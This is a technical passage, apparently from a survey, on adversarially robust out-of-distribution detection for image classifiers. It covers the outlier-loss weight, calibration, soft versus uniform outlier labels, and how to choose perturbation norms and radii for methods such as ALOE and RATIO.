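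$$-\sum_{y=1}^{K}\Big[p_{\text{in}}(x)\,p(y|x) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\,p_{\text{out}}(x)\Big]\log q_y$$

to the objective. A sum of this form is smallest when each $q_y$ is proportional to the bracket in front of its logarithm, which gives

$$q_y = \frac{p(y|x)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) proves an equivalent result for outlier exposure. The ideal prediction is a mixture of the true label probabilities and the uniform distribution, and the weight on the uniform distribution grows with $\lambda$ and with the density of outliers.

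Two numbers determine the confidence. One is the density ratio $r = p_{\text{in}}(x)/p_{\text{out}}(x)$, which is large where inliers are common and outliers are rare. The other is the largest true label probability, $m = \max_y p(y|x)$, which is 1 for an unmistakable ship and lower for a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog. In terms of these,

$$S(x) - \frac{1}{K} = \Big(m - \frac{1}{K}\Big)\frac{r}{r+\lambda}.$$

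The fraction $r/(r+\lambda)$ is the probability that $x$ is an inlier in a population with $\lambda$ outliers per inlier. Confidence thus combines certainty about the label with the probability that the image is an inlier.

Consider two images with $K = 10$. Image A has a clear label but is equally typical of inliers and outliers, so $m = 1$ and $r = 1$. Image B has an ambiguous label but is nine times as typical of inliers, so $m = 0.6$ and $r = 9$.

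| $\lambda$ | Confidence of A | Confidence of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

The order of the two images reverses at $\lambda = 1$. The weight therefore affects which image the detector rejects first, which moving the threshold afterwards cannot do. The ideal confidence ranks images almost entirely by $m$ when $\lambda$ is very small, and by $(m - 1/K)\,r$ when $\lambda$ is very large.

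No value of $\lambda$ makes the ideal confidence rank inputs by $r$ alone, although that would be the best possible ranking if the test outliers came from the same distribution as the auxiliary ones. For example, an inlier whose label is completely ambiguous has $m = 1/K$, so its ideal confidence is the minimum even if no outlier resembles it.

Mixing the two kinds of certainty can help in practice. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with an extra class for outliers, using OpenImages photographs as auxiliary outliers. They could calculate both the probability that an image is an inlier and the score that outlier exposure uses implicitly from the same network. The table gives the FPR95 on clean images.

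| Score | New OpenImages photographs | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Average of seven other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being an inlier | 0.05% | 2.4% | 72.0% | 18.8% |
| Implicit score of outlier exposure | 1.7% | 7.7% | 55.2% | 16.6% |

The first score was better on new images from the training source, as the theory predicts. The second score was much better on CIFAR-100, whose images look like CIFAR-10 images but show other classes. With CIFAR-100 as the inliers, the order of the averages was reversed, at 31.1% against 33.4%. Across all experiments, Bitterwolf and colleagues found only minor differences between the methods and no clear best choice.

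### When perturbed images overlap

Perturbations break the assumption that the best prediction for one image doesn't depend on nearby images. Suppose an inlier and an outlier look quite different when clean, but some image is an allowed perturbation of both, so their worst-case losses cannot both be low. Suppose also that the two are equally frequent in their respective datasets.

If $c$ is the probability of the inlier's correct class at the shared image, the worst-case losses are at least $-\log c$ for the inlier and $h(c)$ for the outlier, where $h$ is the smallest cross-entropy to uniform that a confidence of $c$ allows. The value of $c$ that minimises $-\log c + \lambda h(c)$ is

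$$c = \frac{1 + \lambda/K}{1+\lambda}.$$

With ten classes, this value is 0.70 for $\lambda = 0.5$ and 0.55 for $\lambda = 1$, the same as for image A. The perturbations created an overlap that the clean data did not have.

An attacker can bring both images to this same confidence for any $\lambda$, so changing $\lambda$ cannot make the pair robust to the combined attack. It does determine which attack succeeds on its own against a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.60, the network trained with $\lambda = 0.5$ accepts the shared image, so the outlier attack succeeds and the inlier attack fails. The network trained with $\lambda = 1$ rejects the shared image, so the inlier attack succeeds instead.

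If inliers and outliers did not overlap even after perturbation, the ideal confidence would be $m$ on every inlier and $1/K$ on every outlier for any positive weight $\lambda$. The predictions of real networks would still depend on $\lambda$, because they use the same parameters for all images and training stops before it reaches the ideal. Bitterwolf and colleagues caution that convergence to the ideal prediction can be infinitely slow. Adversarial training usually leaves a large loss on inliers, so the trade-off between the two losses remains until training ends. The formula can therefore show the direction of the weight's effect but not its size.

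### Calibration and temperature

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that predictions made with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size.

A network that trains on outliers should be underconfident on inliers. For image A with $\lambda = 1$, its ideal confidence is 0.55, although the label is certain if the image is an inlier. This confidence is correct for the mixture of inliers and outliers. Half the images like A are inliers with the predicted label, and if each outlier received a random label, a tenth of the other half would match the prediction too. On a test set without outliers, the network would always be right about such images but only 55% confident.

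Augustin and colleagues observed this underconfidence in RATIO and related it to training on an equal mixture of inliers and outliers. They compared the calibration error on inliers with the error on a test set that was half inliers and half outliers.

| Method | Error on inliers | Error on the half-and-half mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 1.1% | 24.2% |
| RATIO | 20.0% | 6.6% |

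The network trained without outliers was well calibrated on inliers but far too confident when the test data included outliers. RATIO had the opposite problem and was underconfident on inliers. The outlier term is probably the main cause, since standard adversarial training had a calibration error of only 1.1% on inliers.

Hendrycks and colleagues had already argued that calibration tests should include outliers, because deployed systems encounter them too. In their experiments, combining outlier exposure with temperature tuning gave better calibration on mixtures of inliers and outliers than temperature tuning alone.

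Temperature rescaling corrects the confidence scale after training by dividing all logits by a temperature $T$, as ODIN does. Augustin and colleagues fitted a temperature to each network. An underconfident network needs $T < 1$, which makes every prediction sharper. For example, if an inlier has a confidence of 0.70 and an outlier 0.20, with the other nine classes sharing the remainder equally, $T = 0.5$ raises the confidences to 0.98 and 0.36.

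The inlier's confidence is now closer to its accuracy, but the outlier's is further from the minimum of 0.10. Calibration has improved on inliers but worsened on outliers, so the best temperature also depends on how many outliers one expects.

Rescaling barely affects detection, because AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores. When the remaining classes share their probability equally, as in this example, confidence depends only on how far the largest logit exceeds the others, so no positive temperature can change the order. This is always true with two classes. With more classes, rescaling can reverse the order of two images, as ODIN's very high temperature does, but a modest temperature rarely does so. A threshold chosen before rescaling has to change, though, because a threshold of 0.30 would reject the example's outlier before rescaling but accept it afterwards.

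Temperature therefore cannot replace $\lambda$, because it changes the scale for all images, while $\lambda$ changes the network's balance between certainty about the label and certainty that the image is an inlier.

### The weights in ALOE and RATIO

Chen and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.5$ on all datasets for ALOE and for the outlier exposure and AOE networks they compared with it. Hendrycks and colleagues had used the same value for images and 1.0 for text, but they trained most of their image networks normally and then fine-tuned them for ten epochs with clean outliers, whereas ALOE perturbs every image throughout training. A weight that suits this fine-tuning may not suit ALOE, and Chen and colleagues varied the perturbation radius in their additional experiments but not the weight.

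The RATIO paper doesn't state the value of $\lambda$ in its objective, but its description of training on an equal mixture implies a value of 1. It reports no results for other weights either, so neither paper shows how sensitive its results are to this choice. The HALO paper did sweep its loss weights, though for an objective with more terms.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also used $\lambda = 1$ and, based on an ablation, call it a sound choice, but they trained their networks on clean images. If the formula for clean training is a guide to adversarial training, ALOE's smaller weight should favour inliers slightly more than RATIO's does. This is another reason not to compare the two methods' published scores directly.

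The weight is easy to confuse with the proportion of outliers in a batch. ALOE draws twice as many outliers as inliers, yet its outlier term has half the weight. The objective averages each loss over its own images before adding them:

$$\frac{1}{64}\sum_{\text{inliers}} \text{loss} \;+\; 0.5\cdot\frac{1}{128}\sum_{\text{outliers}} \text{loss}.$$

Each inlier has a weight of 1/64 and each outlier a weight of 1/256. Doubling the number of outliers again would halve each outlier's weight and leave the balance between the two losses unchanged. It would make the average outlier gradient less noisy and show the network a wider variety of outliers, but require more computation.

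If an implementation instead averaged all 192 losses together, the outliers would have twice the total weight because there are twice as many of them, and a coefficient of 0.5 on each outlier would act like $\lambda = 1$. In general, the effective weight would be the coefficient multiplied by the ratio of outliers to inliers in the batch. Reusing a published $\lambda$ therefore requires using the same averaging, although the two conventions agree for RATIO because its batches contain 128 of each.

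### The extra clean loss on Restricted ImageNet

For Restricted ImageNet, Augustin and colleagues added a third term, the ordinary cross-entropy on clean inliers. Each update used 128 clean inliers, 128 perturbed inliers and 128 perturbed outliers:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta} -\log p_y(x+\delta)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta} H(\mathcal{U}, p(x+\delta))\Big].$$

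A low loss on the worst perturbation guarantees a low loss on the clean image, since the allowed perturbations include leaving the image unchanged. The separate clean term matters when training cannot make the worst-case loss low. Suppose one inlier has a clean loss of 0.30 and a worst-case loss of 3.0, and training can either reduce the clean loss to 0.05 or reduce the worst-case loss to 2.8. With the perturbed term alone, the second option gives the lower loss, although the image would remain easy to attack. With both terms, the first option reduces the total by 0.25 and the second by only 0.20, assuming that each leaves the other loss unchanged. The clean term therefore protects accuracy on images that the network cannot make robust, which was probably its purpose on a dataset with such large perturbations.

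The second inlier loss also changes the balance between inliers and outliers. If all three terms have a coefficient of 1, the inlier losses have a combined weight of 2, against 1 for the outlier loss. Where perturbations hardly affect the loss, this is equivalent to $\lambda = 0.5$ in the two-term objective. The published Restricted ImageNet results may therefore reflect a lower relative weight for outliers than the CIFAR results.

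### Are uniform labels the right target?

The derivation of the ideal prediction assumes that the target for an outlier is the uniform distribution. For datasets with unequal classes, Hendrycks and colleagues mention using the class frequencies as the target instead, but they found that uniform targets worked well enough. Class frequencies would also cause a problem for detection by confidence. If 60% of the inliers belonged to one class, a perfectly trained network would give every clear outlier a confidence of 0.60. Chen and colleagues avoided the issue on traffic signs by adding rotated, shifted and distorted copies until each of the 43 classes had 10,000 training images.

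Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) raise a more fundamental objection in *AOE*, whose method is unrelated to Chen and colleagues' variant with the same abbreviation. They argue that uniform labels discard useful information. A school bus is an outlier for a network that classifies only cats, dogs and trucks, but it resembles a truck more than a cat. A uniform label gives all three classes the same probability, which Wan and colleagues call over-softening.

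Their first step is to show that a small gradient step towards the uniform label always shrinks the gap between two logits. If $\eta$ is the step size, the new gap between classes $i$ and $j$ is

$$(f_i - f_j) - \eta\,(p_i - p_j).$$

They then bound the separation $\Delta$, the average confidence on inliers minus the average confidence on outliers. Let $\mu_i$ and $\mu_o$ be the average gaps between the two largest logits on inliers and outliers, and $v_o^2$ the variance of that gap on outliers. Their bound is

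$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu_i}} - g(\mu_o) - \frac{1}{2}g'(\mu_o)\,v_o^2 + R, \qquad g(t) = \frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-t}},$$

where $R$ collects the remaining terms. They conclude that shrinking the outliers' gaps moderately improves separation, while shrinking them too much reduces it.

The bound does not support the second half of that conclusion. Leaving $R$ aside and holding $\mu_i$ fixed, the right-hand side is largest when $\mu_o$ and $v_o$ are both zero, that is, when every outlier gets an exactly uniform prediction. The derivation is also weak in the variance term, which should contain the second derivative $g''$. The proof substitutes the larger first derivative and assigns the difference to $R$. With ten classes and $\mu_o = 2$, the first derivative is 0.25 and the second is 0.02, so the difference is not small. Even a correct upper bound on the separation would not show how large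 the separation is.

Uniform labels could still do harm through $\mu_i$. If training the network to give uniform predictions on school buses also lowers its confidence on trucks, the gap in confidence between inliers and outliers shrinks. The ideal prediction is also less confident on inliers wherever auxiliary outliers resemble them.

The proposed remedy replaces the uniform label with the network's prediction at a temperature $T > 1$, which the method learns during training. Suppose the logits for a school bus are 2 for truck and 0 for cat and dog. The prediction is 79% truck, and with $T = 2$ the label becomes 58% truck and 21% for each of the others. A gradient step towards this label reduces the gap between the truck logit and the others less than half as much as a step towards the uniform label.

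However, the softened label is always closer to uniform than the current prediction, so repeated steps with a fixed $T$ would still end at the uniform distribution if nothing opposed them. The method slows the pull towards uniform, and because the inlier loss competes with that pull, slowing it can preserve some of the resemblance to a truck. To that extent, the method works like a smaller $\lambda$ that varies from image to image.

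On clean images, the softened labels improved detection. Wan and colleagues compared them with ordinary outlier exposure on a ResNet-18, with separate results for outliers that resemble the inliers (near) and quite different ones (far). The table gives the FPR95 when the temperature is trained together with the network.

| Inliers | Near, uniform labels | Near, softened labels | Far, uniform labels | Far, softened labels |
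|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 17.4% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.7% | 30.1% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet subset, 200 classes | 52.6% | 50.8% | 35.2% | 33.1% |

The largest gain was 8.7 points, on far outliers for CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18. In the same setting, the gain was only 1.3 points with a WideResNet and 2.1 with a DenseNet. Random soft labels, which contain no information about resemblance, achieved about half of the ResNet-18 improvement, lowering the figure to 50.2%. Preserving the relation between school buses and trucks may account for the rest, but something simpler evidently helps too. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their labels have little advantage when the auxiliary outliers are far from all known classes, because the labels are then nearly uniform.

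They did not test any attacks, and softened labels could make a detector easier to attack. With a uniform label, a low worst-case loss forces the confidence close to $1/K$, but with a label that is 58% truck, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.58, so a low loss no longer guarantees low confidence. Computing the label from a perturbed outlier would be worse. If the perturbation raised the truck's logit from 2 to 5, the prediction would be 99% truck and the softened label 86% truck, so training would reward the overconfidence it should remove. An adversarial version would at least have to compute the label from the clean image, and no experiment has shown whether that would be enough.

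### Choosing the weight without the test outliers

Tuning $\lambda$ on the outliers used in the final test would overstate performance, because nobody knows the real outliers in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues chose their weights using separate validation outliers and required that accuracy hardly change. The same approach works for ALOE and RATIO if the validation includes attacks.

1. Set aside some labelled inliers and several kinds of outliers for validation. The outliers should come from neither the auxiliary collection nor the final test. Validating on the auxiliary source can hide serious failures, such as the one on CIFAR-100 in Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiment.
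2. Fix the radii, the batch sizes and the way the losses are averaged. Then train with a few widely spaced weights, such as 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2.
3. Discard any network whose accuracy on clean inliers falls by more than an agreed amount, for example one percentage point.
4. For each remaining network, choose a threshold on clean validation inliers. Measure false alarms under the inlier attack and missed outliers under the outlier attack at that threshold, using attacks on the confidence and not on the label.
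5. Choose the weight with the lowest expected cost, given how common outliers are likely to be and how much each kind of error matters. Fit a temperature afterwards if users will read the confidence as a probability, and convert the threshold to the new scale.

Using more than one attack in the fourth step is advisable, because Lee and colleagues' results with PGD and CW suggest that a weight chosen with PGD alone could be too large.

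As an example of the last step, suppose $\lambda = 0.5$ gives 10% false alarms and 30% missed outliers under attack, while $\lambda = 1$ gives 16% and 20%. Suppose also that there are 20 inliers for every outlier, and that a missed outlier does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. If one false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm per 21 images is $20 \times 0.10 + 10 \times 0.30 = 5.0$ with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $20 \times 0.16 + 10 \times 0.20 = 5.2$ with $\lambda = 1$. If a missed outlier does twenty times as much harm, the totals are 8.0 and 7.2, so the larger weight is better.

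This calculation already includes the expected ratio of outliers to inliers, so $\lambda$ does not have to equal that ratio. If only one image in a thousand were an outlier, setting $\lambda$ to 0.001 would leave the network with almost no training on outliers. It is safer to train with a $\lambda$ that produces a good ranking and account for the rarity of outliers when setting the threshold.

Testing each weight takes a full training run, and results vary by chance from run to run, so it makes more sense to repeat the two best candidates with new random seeds than to try many intermediate values. Changing the weight during training is probably not worth much effort. Wan and colleagues compared fixed weights of 0.5 and 1 with three schedules that rose gradually to about 1, and all five gave similar results on clean images.

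## Choosing the perturbation norm and the two radii

Training on the joint objective prepares a network only for perturbations allowed by the chosen norm and radii, so these choices define what "robust" means for the detector. ALOE lets each colour value change by at most the same small amount in both inliers and outliers. RATIO limits the total change to an image, with a larger limit for outliers than for inliers.

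### What each norm permits

Under an $\ell_2$ radius, unlike an $\ell_\infty$ radius, an attacker can make a large change in one spot by leaving the rest of the image nearly alone. For a perturbation $\delta$ of an image with $d$ colour values, the two sizes always satisfy

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

The left inequality is an equality if only one value changes, and the right one is if all values change by the same magnitude. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has $d = 3 \cdot 32 \cdot 32 = 3072$, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55.4. The table applies these bounds to the radii in the ALOE and RATIO experiments and to 8/255, a common choice in other work. Changes are in levels on the 0–255 scale.

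| Radius | Largest change to a single value | Change if all values move equally | Greatest $\ell_2$ length |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 1/255 | 1 | 1 | 0.22 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 4 | 4 | 0.87 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 8 | 8 | 1.74 |
| $\ell_2$, 0.25 | 64 | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 128 | 2.3 | 0.50 |
| $\ell_2$, 1.0 | 255 | 4.6 | 1.00 |

With an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.0, an attacker can raise one colour value from zero to full brightness, or shift every value in a 4 × 4 patch by 36 levels, which a person would notice. With an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, the attacker can change all 3,072 values at once, but each by at most 8 levels.

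The $\ell_2$ ball of radius 1.0 contains every perturbation of up to 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$, so a network that is robust to every perturbation in this ball is also robust to those. The largest $\ell_2$ ball that fits inside the 8/255 $\ell_\infty$ set has a radius of only 8/255, or 0.03, because a longer perturbation could put all its length into one value. The 8/255 $\ell_\infty$ set and the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 1.0 overlap, but neither contains the other.

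### Scaling the radius with image size

Augustin and colleagues used inlier radii of 0.25 and 0.5 and an outlier radius of 1.0 for images of 32 × 32 pixels. For Restricted ImageNet, at 224 × 224, they used 1.75, 3.5 and 7.0. They explain the increase only by the higher resolution, but all three radii grew by a factor of exactly 7, which is the square root of the growth in dimension:

$$\sqrt{\frac{3\cdot 224^2}{3\cdot 32^2}} = \frac{224}{32} = 7.$$

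The rule keeps the change per colour value constant. If the perturbation is spread evenly over the image, a length of 7.0 on the large image changes each value by 4.6 levels, as does a length of 1.0 on the small image. The perturbation's length also grows by a factor of 7 if the small image and its perturbation are enlarged together so that each pixel becomes a 7 × 7 block. An $\ell_\infty$ radius does not need to be scaled this way.

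However, the scaled radius permits much stronger local changes than the original one. On the large image, an attacker can concentrate a perturbation of length 7.0 in one 32 × 32 patch, about 2% of the area, and change every value there by 32 levels.

Augustin and colleagues saw the opposite tendency when they generated images by maximising a class's confidence on Restricted ImageNet. The perturbations often overlaid the original image with transparent class structures, such as several separate dog heads, and the networks classified some of the results with extremely high confidence. They attribute this to combining high-dimensional images with an $\ell_2$ limit, which favours many small changes over a few concentrated ones, and suggest that a more localised limit may suit high-resolution images better.

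### How far apart inliers and outliers must be

The two radii compete for the space between inliers and outliers. Let $x$ be an inlier and $z$ an outlier, and measure both radii in the same norm. Suppose their distance $D = \|x - z\|$ is at most $\epsilon_i + \epsilon_o$, and consider the image

$$w = x + \frac{\epsilon_i}{\epsilon_i+\epsilon_o}\,(z - x).$$

Its distance from $x$ is $\epsilon_i D/(\epsilon_i+\epsilon_o) \le \epsilon_i$, and its distance from $z$ is $\epsilon_o D/(\epsilon_i+\epsilon_o) \le \epsilon_o$. It is a valid image because each of its colour values lies between those of $x$ and $z$. An attacker can thus reach $w$ from either side. If the detector accepts $w$, the outlier attack succeeds, and if it rejects $w$, the inlier attack succeeds. Perfect robustness therefore requires

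$$\|x - z\| > \epsilon_i + \epsilon_o \quad\text{for every inlier } x \text{ and every outlier } z.$$

The condition is also sufficient for a perfect detector to exist. When it holds, the triangle inequality implies that no image lies both within $\epsilon_i$ of an inlier and within $\epsilon_o$ of an outlier, so a detector that accepts exactly the images within $\epsilon_i$ of some inlier makes no mistakes. For perturbed inliers to be classified correctly as well, inliers of different classes must be more than $2\epsilon_i$ apart.

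Suppose inliers fill the range from 0 to 3 on a line, outliers start at 6, and the detector accepts everything below a threshold. The gap between inliers and outliers is 3.

| $\epsilon_i$ | $\epsilon_o$ | Thresholds that withstand both attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 to 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 to 4.0 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 to 4.5 |
| 1.0 | 2.5 | none |

In the last row, the inlier at 3 can move up to 4 and the outlier at 6 can move down to 3.5, so no threshold separates them. The radii in the second and third rows have the same sum and leave the same amount of room for a threshold, but in different places.

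Real photographs rarely come close to this limit. If two small images differ by 51 levels at each colour value, their $\ell_2$ distance is 11, while RATIO's radii sum to at most 1.5. An inlier and an outlier within 1.5 of each other would be near-copies, differing by 7 levels or less on average. This can happen when the outliers come from the same collection as the inliers, as with CIFAR and Tiny Images.

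The condition guarantees only that a perfect detector exists, and a network may be unable to learn it. Suppose confidence should stay at or above 0.70 around an inlier and at or below 0.50 around an outlier 2 units away. With an inlier radius of 0.25 and an outlier radius of 1.0, confidence has to fall by 0.20 over the remaining 0.75 units. Raising the inlier radius to 0.5 leaves only 0.5 units, so confidence has to fall 1.5 times as steeply. On real images, this steepness and the need to tell the classes apart probably limit the radii more than the distance between images does.

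If the two terms use different norms, their radii cannot be added directly, but converting them to a common norm gives a safe bound. For example, an inlier radius of 1/255 in $\ell_\infty$ converts to about 0.22 in $\ell_2$. If the outlier radius is 1.0 in $\ell_2$, an $\ell_2$ distance above 0.22 + 1.0 = 1.22 between an inlier and an outlier is enough to keep their perturbation sets from overlapping.

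### Why RATIO perturbs outliers further

On small images, RATIO's outlier radius is four times the smaller of its two inlier radii and twice the larger. Augustin and colleagues don't explain the difference, but their experiments suggest possible reasons.

First, large perturbations reduce accuracy less when applied to outliers than to inliers. With standard adversarial training, doubling the inlier radius from 0.25 to 0.5 lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.0% to 90.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.8% to 70.6% on CIFAR-100. ACET, which perturbs only outliers and uses the same outlier radii as RATIO, was within half a point of ordinary training on house numbers and Restricted ImageNet, and about two points below it on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network. The difference makes sense because a perturbed inlier must stay on the right side of every class boundary, whereas the target for a perturbed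 outlier is the same uniform prediction everywhere.

The other reason for a large outlier radius is that a small one would have left a wider range of radii at which the network is confident without visible class features. Augustin and colleagues tracked the average confidence around unseen outliers as the attack radius grew. With ordinary training, outlier exposure and standard adversarial training, confidence was already high at radii where class features had usually not appeared yet. With RATIO and ACET, it became high only at larger radii, where real features can be present.

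A large outlier radius can also harm known classes that resemble the outliers. Most of RATIO's failures to generate convincing CIFAR-100 images were in the classes girl, woman, boy and man. Tiny Images contains many pictures of people, and Augustin and colleagues suspect that requiring uniform predictions throughout a neighbourhood around each picture damaged these classes.

### Doubling RATIO's inlier radius

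RATIO's two versions differ only in the inlier radius, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of its effect. Each cell gives the result for the smaller radius, then the larger. The last column gives the share of test images that would have to be attacked for the larger radius to give more correct labels overall.

| Inliers | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Worst-case AUROC | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
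| CIFAR-10 | 93.5% → 91.1% | 70.5% → 73.3% | 84.3% → 83.6% | 46% |
| House numbers | 96.8% → 94.3% | 64.8% → 68.4% | 97.5% → 97.5% | 41% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.4% → 69.2% | 42.4% → 45.6% | 54.5% → 55.5% | 62% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 95.5% → 93.9% | 43.0% → 49.2% | differs by at most 0.1 points on each outlier set | 21% |

The first two columns give the break-even share. On CIFAR-10, the larger radius loses 2.4 points on clean images and gains 2.8 on attacked ones, so the loss and gain balance when the share $a$ of images that are attacked satisfies $2.4(1-a) = 2.8a$, which gives 46%. Few systems are attacked that often, and Augustin and colleagues recommend the smaller radius for CIFAR-10. But a wrong label under attack may do more harm than an ordinary mistake, which would lower the break-even share.

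The inlier radius hardly affected the worst-case AUROC, a test that perturbs only outliers. In standard adversarial training, however, doubling the radius raised the worst-case AUROC from 42.0% to 57.4% on CIFAR-10. Larger inlier perturbations seem to give some protection around outliers when training includes no outliers, but to add little once the outliers are perturbed too. Augustin and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 test images and tracked the average confidence in the correct label, which they say declines reasonably for RATIO as the attack radius grows. They did not measure how many false alarms such attacks would cause, so the effect of the inlier radius on that number remains unknown.

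The advantage of the larger radius is clearer under stronger label attacks. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under three attacks, although all four networks were trained only with $\ell_2$ perturbations.

| Method and inlier radius | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | $\ell_2$, 1.0 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, 0.25 | 65.0% | 20.8% | 14.3% |
| Standard adversarial training, 0.5 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 30.6% |
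| RATIO, 0.25 | 70.5% | 34.2% | 29.2% |
| RATIO, 0.5 | 73.3% | 44.1% | 37.7% |

At an attack radius of 1.0, the larger inlier radius improved RATIO by 9.9 points, and the break-even share falls to 20%. RATIO with the smaller inlier radius matched standard adversarial training with the larger one at an attack radius of 0.5, but was 4 points worse at 1.0. Perturbed outliers can therefore make up for a smaller inlier radius against the weaker attack, but not fully against the stronger one.

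The last column shows that protection carries over between norms to some extent. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of size 8/255 can have an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, well above that of any perturbation used to train these networks. Yet these perturbations lowered accuracy by only 5 to 8 points more than $\ell_2$ perturbations of length 1.0 did.

### ALOE at radii from 1/255 to 4/255

Chen and colleagues tested ALOE at four radii, with traffic signs and CIFAR-10 as inliers. At each radius, they trained new networks with standard adversarial training, AOE and ALOE, then ran the combined attack at the same radius. The table gives the AUROC when plain confidence is the score.

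| Radius | Traffic signs, outlier exposure | Traffic signs, ALOE | CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | CIFAR-10, AOE | CIFAR-10, ALOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 96.1% | 99.0% | 66.7% | 78.4% | 91.3% |
| 2/255 | 83.1% | 95.9% | 56.0% | 66.9% | 83.3% |
| 3/255 | 68.6% | 91.2% | 49.9% | 54.4% | 73.5% |
| 4/255 | 66.9% | 89.5% | 48.0% | 59.2% | 75.5% |

ALOE stayed ahead at every radius, and its lead over outlier exposure on traffic signs grew from 3 points to 23. On CIFAR-10, its protection weakened quickly as the radius grew. At 4/255, a threshold that accepted 95% of attacked inliers also accepted 83% of attacked outliers.

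ALOE did slightly better on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 than at 3/255, and AOE did almost 5 points better. A single network tested with an exact search could not do better at the larger radius, which allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. But Chen and colleagues trained a different network for each radius, and trained each only once, so chance in training may explain the rise.

The attack may also have been relatively weak at 4/255. It always took ten steps of 1/255, and moving a value from one edge of its range to the other takes six steps at 3/255 and eight at 4/255, which leaves fewer for corrections. Results for the outlier exposure network, which was the same at every radius, support this explanation: its AUROC on traffic signs fell by 13 and 14 points with the first two increases in radius and by less than 2 with the third. Neither explanation is a reason to think that training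 at 4/255 is better than training at 3/255.

The sweep changed the training and attack radii together, for both inliers and outliers. It shows how much harder the task becomes as perturbations grow, but not whether a network trained at 4/255 would be more robust to a 1/255 attack than one trained at 1/255, or whether the inlier or outlier training radius matters more.

### How large a perturbation keeps an image's meaning

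Training with a large radius makes sense only if the target is still correct for the perturbed image. If a perturbation adds a recognisable cat to an outlier, it is a mistake to train the model to make a uniform prediction. Chen and colleagues defined robust detection using perturbations that preserve an image's meaning, then used a small $\ell_\infty$ ball as a practical substitute. Others disagree about how large such a ball can be.

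Augustin and colleagues question whether to train for robustness beyond an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.0 on small images. They ran 500-step attacks on robust networks to maximise confidence in a chosen class, and features of that class appeared at this radius on both CIFAR-10 and house-number images. Across the radii they tried, the features included pointed ears for cats, wheels for cars and antlers for deer.

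Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 8/255 leave the image's meaning unchanged. They criticise the 1/255 radius as a choice that protects ordinary accuracy, and call for training and testing at 8/255. As evidence, they show inliers and outliers before and after an attack on an adversarially trained network. The images in each pair look alike, although the attack changed their detection scores a great deal.

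The $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 that one group considers harmless allows perturbations with an $\ell_2$ length of up to 1.74, while the other group saw new features at an $\ell_2$ radius of only 1.0. Both observations can be correct, because length is a poor guide to visibility. An $\ell_2$ attack can concentrate its entire change in a small, high-contrast feature such as an ear. At 8/255, the ear could differ from its original colours by only 8 levels, and most of the 1.74 would have to come from faint changes elsewhere in the image.

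A few good examples are enough to show that some perturbation of length 1.0 adds class features, but showing that 8/255 is harmless requires ruling out every perturbation in the set, so finding an attack that looks like noise is not enough. A better test would use a robust network to search the 8/255 set for perturbations that draw class features, then ask people what they see. Neither Azizmalayeri and colleagues nor Augustin and colleagues report a test with human viewers.

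The argument for a limit at 1.0 also has gaps. The published examples of changes to inliers start from images that every tested network had misclassified. Some of these are mislabelled or hard to recognise, so their apparent class may be easier to change than a typical image's. Other examples were selected randomly to avoid showing only the best pictures, but they use a radius of 3.0, so they don't show how often features appear at 1.0. Even when features of a second class are visible, the first class may still be recognisable.

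The critical radius varies between images. On high-contrast house numbers, Augustin and colleagues found it very difficult to produce a meaningful new digit even with a perturbation of length 3.0. On some CIFAR-10 outliers, RATIO's confidence rose to 100% without any interpretable feature appearing, so high confidence alone does not show that the meaning has changed. A single radius for a whole dataset is therefore too large for some images and unnecessarily small for others.

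### Setting the norm and radii from a threat

The choice of norm should depend on what an attacker could change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm describes faint noise across the whole picture well, while $\ell_2$ is a better fit for a few stronger local changes. If both are plausible, an $\ell_2$ radius of $\sqrt{d}$ times the $\ell_\infty$ limit covers both in principle. But that radius can be too large to preserve the picture's meaning, so it may be better to use a smaller one and test against each kind of attack separately. A sticker that covers part of an object can exceed any reasonable radius in either norm and needs a different kind of limit.

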